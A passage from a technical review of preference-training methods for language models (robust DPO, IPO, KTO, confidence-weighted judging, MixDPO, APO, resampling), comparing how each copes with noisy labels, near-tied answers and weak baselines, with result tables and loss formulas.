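| IPO, 40% reversed | 0.82 |
| Robust DPO, 40% reversed | 0.99 |

IPO's score does not support the practitioners' advice to prefer it for noisy data, although this is one small and easy task.

With real data, the developer has to estimate ε. For Anthropic's HH dataset, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tried four values from 0.1 to 0.4 and kept 0.1, which gave the best accuracy on held-out pairs. With Llama-2-7B, robust DPO improved the win rate over the SFT model by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for DPO. But the held-out labels come from the same source as the training labels, so choosing ε by held-out accuracy cannot detect an error that the judge makes consistently. Setting ε too high is also risky. If people really split 60 to 40 over two answers and the developer sets ε to 0.4, the loss treats the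 minority's votes as errors and widens the margin without limit.

Even with the right value of ε, robust DPO does not recover the information lost to wrong labels. According to their theory, it needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with correct labels, which is 25 times as many at ε = 0.4. The theory also assumes that the SFT model's answers cover the relevant features well. This may not hold for a baseline that never writes certain good answers.

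*CompassDPO* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that robust DPO slowed the decline in performance on a safety dataset with up to 30% of labels reversed, but performance still fell noticeably at the higher rates. Dr. DPO, which changes how much each pair counts, was the strongest existing method in that test. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), which introduced Dr. DPO, acknowledges that the method's extra parameter may need tuning too.

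The correction does less for the other losses. It only raises IPO's target margin from 1/(2τ) to 1/[2τ(1 − 2ε)], which a developer could also do by lowering τ. With equal class weights, it only rescales KTO's loss, because KTO's losses for a right and a wrong label add up to a constant.

Instead of assuming one error rate for every pair, a developer can estimate how reliable each label is. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* trains a small language model as a judge on 30% of a human-labelled dataset, and the judge then labels the other 70%. It gives each answer a score s, and the pair's loss is multiplied by

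Weight = 2σ(s_chosen − s_rejected) − 1

If the judge estimates its own accuracy correctly, σ(s_chosen − s_rejected) is the probability that the label is right. A label with an 80% chance of being right gets a weight of 0.6, and one with a 50% chance gets zero. In one pair from Anthropic's data, both answers read "You're welcome", and the weight was 0.03.

The table shows averages over three datasets. Each figure is the share of prompts on which a separate reward model scored the trained model's answer higher than the answer from the SFT model it started from.

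| Trained model and loss | Human labels | Small judge, unweighted | Small judge, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-13B, DPO | 58.4% | 57.9% | 60.3% |
| OPT-13B, IPO | 58.3% | 57.9% | 61.5% |
| OPT-13B, robust DPO | 56.3% | 55.5% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DPO | 73.7% | 74.8% | 75.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, IPO | 74.6% | 73.7% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, robust DPO | 73.5% | 74.6% | 77.3% |

Weighting helped under all three losses. The first column is also an independent test of robust DPO with ε set to 0.1, which did no better than DPO on ordinary human labels.

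Some of the gain probably comes from a better judge. The unweighted column follows an earlier method whose judges agreed with the human labels 54.9% of the time on average, compared with 64.8% for the new ones. With the new judge in both runs, weighting raised the average score of OPT-1.3B, a smaller model, from 66.7% to 71.8%. But the results come from single runs, and the paper reports two different scores for this model with human labels on the full Anthropic dataset, 64.4% in one comparison and 71.5% in another, an unexplained difference larger than the gain. The SFT versions also differ because each learned from the answers its own judge chose, so a model could score well partly because its starting point was worse.

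Confidence weighting fails when the judge is confidently wrong. In another test, the researchers added examples to the judge's training data in which harmful answers were marked as preferred. As the share of these examples rose from 5% to 20%, the trained model's harmlessness score fell from 69.3% to 65.1% with weighting and from 70.1% to 62.2% without it, so weighting reduced the decline but did not prevent it. Likewise, if a judge reliably prefers longer answers, its length-based labels would receive high weights.

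### Answers too close to rank

Developers often throw away pairs whose answers have nearly equal ratings. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, keep these pairs but don't use them as comparisons. Their method, MixDPO, uses the ratings that come with UltraFeedback. It first runs DPO on pairs whose ratings differ by at least 0.5, starting with the widest gaps. It then runs SFT on the chosen answers from the other 7,387 pairs, about an eighth of the data. They reason that either of two good answers is a reasonable example to copy, even if the two make a poor comparison.

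They started from versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B that had been through SFT on UltraChat. GPT-4.1 judged the answers.

| Model and training | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% | 20.4% | 5.94 |
| Llama-3-8B, MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% | 16.6% | 6.17 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 5.1% | 4.7% | 10.0% | 5.14 |
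| Mistral-7B, MixDPO | 7.7% | 6.7% | 10.2% | 5.55 |

MixDPO won on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench but lost to DPO on Arena-Hard with Llama. The DPO models came from another team's release, so different settings may explain part of the gaps. A fairer comparison kept the first stage fixed and varied only the treatment of the close pairs. Using SFT on those pairs gave a better length-corrected score than using more DPO or leaving them out, with little loss in the raw score.

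The method's results depend heavily on the threshold the developer chooses. When Pang and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to 1.5, half of the pairs went to SFT, and Llama's length-corrected score fell from 14.4% to 3.8%, about the same as before preference training. Its raw score fell to 2.6%, well below the original 10.2%.

It is also sensitive to errors in the ratings. To test this, Pang and colleagues ranked the pairs by rating gap and swapped the closest tenth with the next closest tenth, so that SFT received the wrong group. The length-corrected score dropped to 8.7%, slightly below DPO's, while the raw score stayed well above DPO's at 30.3%. The error was mild, because many of the swapped pairs had similar gaps, but it removed the whole length-corrected advantage.

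The rule could do harm when the pairs come from a weak baseline's own answers. In the four-candidate example, 81 of 100 pairs contained two wrong answers. If the judge rated wrong answers alike, the rule would send most of those pairs to SFT, and the model would learn to copy wrong answers. UltraFeedback avoids this problem because other models wrote its answers.

DPO on ties does not work well either. Pang and colleagues trained Llama on 2,000 pairs whose two answers had equal ratings, once with high-rated answers and once with low-rated ones. Its length-corrected score fell from 3.7% to 2.7% and 2.9%, so even good answers did not help when the choice of preferred answer was arbitrary. In the same experiment, Mistral's score rose slightly in both cases. A developer whose ratings can't separate good ties from bad ones should probably drop the ties.

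### Two bad answers

If neither candidate contains a correct answer, no reweighting method can recover one. Delta learning can still use the pair if one answer is clearly less bad, and with KTO the developer can label both undesirable. Otherwise, someone has to supply a better answer to use as the chosen one.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compares four datasets of preference pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, built from 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. In the first, Llama wrote an answer and GPT-4-turbo revised it as little as possible. The revision became the chosen answer and the original became the rejected one. In the second, GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen answer from scratch. In the other two, a judge chose between existing answers, which were written by Llama in one dataset and by other models in the other.

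The revisions shared 43% of their distinct tokens with the originals, compared with 24% for the answers GPT-4-turbo wrote from scratch. In one example, Llama had counted two Parisian restaurants in a table that listed three. The revision corrected the count and kept most of the surrounding text. An answer written from scratch would also have changed the layout, tone and length, and DPO can widen the margin between the two answers by learning any of those differences.

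The revised pairs gave the best results of the four datasets. With the best loss function, they raised the model's score by 7.65% on MixEval-Hard, a test that correlates well with human rankings, and closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4-turbo. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also report that training on high-quality answers can make a model worse if the pairs differ in several uncontrolled ways. This fits Lahlou and colleagues' results with rejected arithmetic steps.

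An external answer is therefore too different from the model's own when the two are easier to tell apart by style than by content. It can also rely on knowledge the model doesn't have, as with the household-game corrections that named hidden objects. Minimally revising the model's own answers reduces the first problem, but it is less suited to a baseline whose answers need replacing, because little can be kept of an answer that is wrong from its first line.

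Close revisions carry a different risk, likelihood displacement, because the model may represent the two answers as very similar. To counter it, the developer can add an explicit push on the chosen answer:

DPO with a supervised term = −log σ(βu) − (α/T) log π(y_w | x)

where T is the number of tokens in the chosen answer and α sets the strength of the term. With β = 0.01, α = 1 and a 200-token answer, the two parts push the chosen answer up equally hard at the start, with strength 0.005 each. As with ORPO, the training then gradually becomes ordinary SFT.

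The evidence for this remedy is mixed. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, a supervised term prevented the fall in refusals. When Pang and colleagues added such a term to DPO on UltraFeedback, Llama's length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score dropped from 9.4% to 4.3% and its raw score from 16.8% to 8.5%. In the same setup, filtering by Razin and colleagues' CHES score also did worse than plain DPO, with length-corrected scores of 8.1% when it kept 90% of the pairs and 6.2% when it kept half. A different α might have done better, but the two studies are compatible. Displacement may be harmless in general instruction-following, in which case keeping the chosen answer probable would limit what the model can learn.

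With a supervised term, the model learns any mistakes in the answers it trains on, as it does with ORPO and with Ren and Sutherland's remedy of SFT on both answers.

Anchored Preference Optimization (APO) lets the developer decide whether the chosen answer should become more or less likely. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues point out that a label records only which answer is better. If the chosen answers deserve 8 out of 10, the rejected ones 6, and the model already writes answers worth 9, raising the chosen answers' probability could make the model worse. This situation is common; about 80% of UltraFeedback's preferred answers came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

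They propose two losses. In the form that *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025) gives for both, with r_w and r_l as the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers,

APO-zero loss = −σ(βr_w) + σ(βr_l)

APO-down loss = σ(βr_w) − σ(βu)

APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. It suits chosen answers that are better than the model's own, and it is the simplified relative of KTO that Gorbatovski and colleagues tested. APO-down lowers the probability of both answers while widening the margin between them. At the first step, the two terms of its loss push the chosen answer equally in opposite directions, so only the rejected one falls. After that, for any given fall in the rejected answer's log-ratio, the loss would be lowest if the chosen answer's log-ratio fell half as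 far, assuming the two could move independently.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared both APO variants with DPO, KTO and SFT on their four datasets, and an APO variant did best on each. But in a later comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues, APO-zero did worse than DPO on both Llama models.

APO-zero is the natural choice for a weak baseline trained on good external answers. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) also describes the variant as meant for chosen answers worth learning from. The choice is harder when the training pairs come from the baseline's own answers. In the four-candidate example, the chosen answers were better on average than the baseline's ordinary ones, so APO-zero fits the rule, but 85% of the answers it would make more likely are wrong. APO-down would make those wrong answers less likely, but also the few correct ones. A developer with a checker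 could apply APO-zero to pairs with a correct chosen answer and APO-down to the rest, though the probability APO-down removes may still go to other wrong answers.

### Too few correct answers

A baseline that occasionally succeeds can supply its own correct answers if the developer samples enough candidates. If each candidate is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one correct answer among n is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 90% chance, the developer needs

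n = log 0.1 / log(1 − p)

rounded up to a whole number.

| Chance that one answer is correct | Candidates needed for a 90% chance of a correct one |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 230 |
| 0.05 | 45 |
| 0.15 | 15 |
| 0.40 | 5 |

The weak baseline from the earlier example (p = 0.05) therefore needs nine times as many candidates as the strong one (p = 0.40). Extra candidates don't help with prompts that the model never solves.

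The judge also has to pick the correct answer out of all the wrong ones, which gets harder as the pool grows because each extra wrong answer is another chance for an error in scoring to put a wrong answer first. If the judge scores every candidate with normally distributed errors and prefers a correct answer to a wrong one 80% of the time, its top choice among four candidates from the weak baseline is correct for about 12% of prompts. With 45 candidates, its top choice is correct for only about 32%, although the pool contains a correct answer for 90%. An automatic checker that never accepts a wrong answer would find a correct one for all of that 90%, so large pools are far more useful for mathematics or code, where answers can be checked automatically, than for essays.

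If training works, the number of candidates needed falls quickly from one round to the next. A model that improves from p = 0.05 to p = 0.15 needs only a third as many. This is a practical reason to sample again after each round, which also keeps the pairs closer to on-policy. Kim and colleagues got modest gains from two rounds of this kind with an already capable model and a good reward model.

An experiment in the confidence-weighting study shows how much resampling depends on the judge. In online DPO, the current model writes two new answers to each prompt, a judge labels them, and the model immediately trains on the pair. The researchers ran this with Qwen2.5-3B and compared a public reward model with their own small judge, trained on a fixed set of human-labelled pairs. As before, the figures show how often the trained model's answer scored above its SFT version's.

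| Training of Qwen2.5-3B | Anthropic HH | TL;DR (summaries) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on fixed pairs, human labels | 66.0% | 55.0% |
| Online DPO, public reward model | 85.3% | 66.9% |
| Online DPO, small judge, weighted | 55.1% | 46.2% |

With the public reward model, resampling did much better than training on fixed pairs, but with the small judge it did worse. On summaries, the model trained with the small judge usually scored below its starting point. Weighting by confidence made little difference, since the unweighted judge gave 56.3% and 44.1%. The two judges were similar in size, so size alone does not explain the gap. The researchers attribute the failure to the small judge's training data, which differed considerably from the answers the model was now writing. The public reward model may also have shared more of the evaluator's preferences, which would inflate its scores.

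Online DPO in this form would work badly for a very weak baseline even with a perfect judge, because two random answers from the model would rarely include one correct and one incorrect answer. Such a baseline needs a larger pool of answers in the first rounds. The developer also needs to retrain the judge, or at least recheck it, on the new answers as the model changes.
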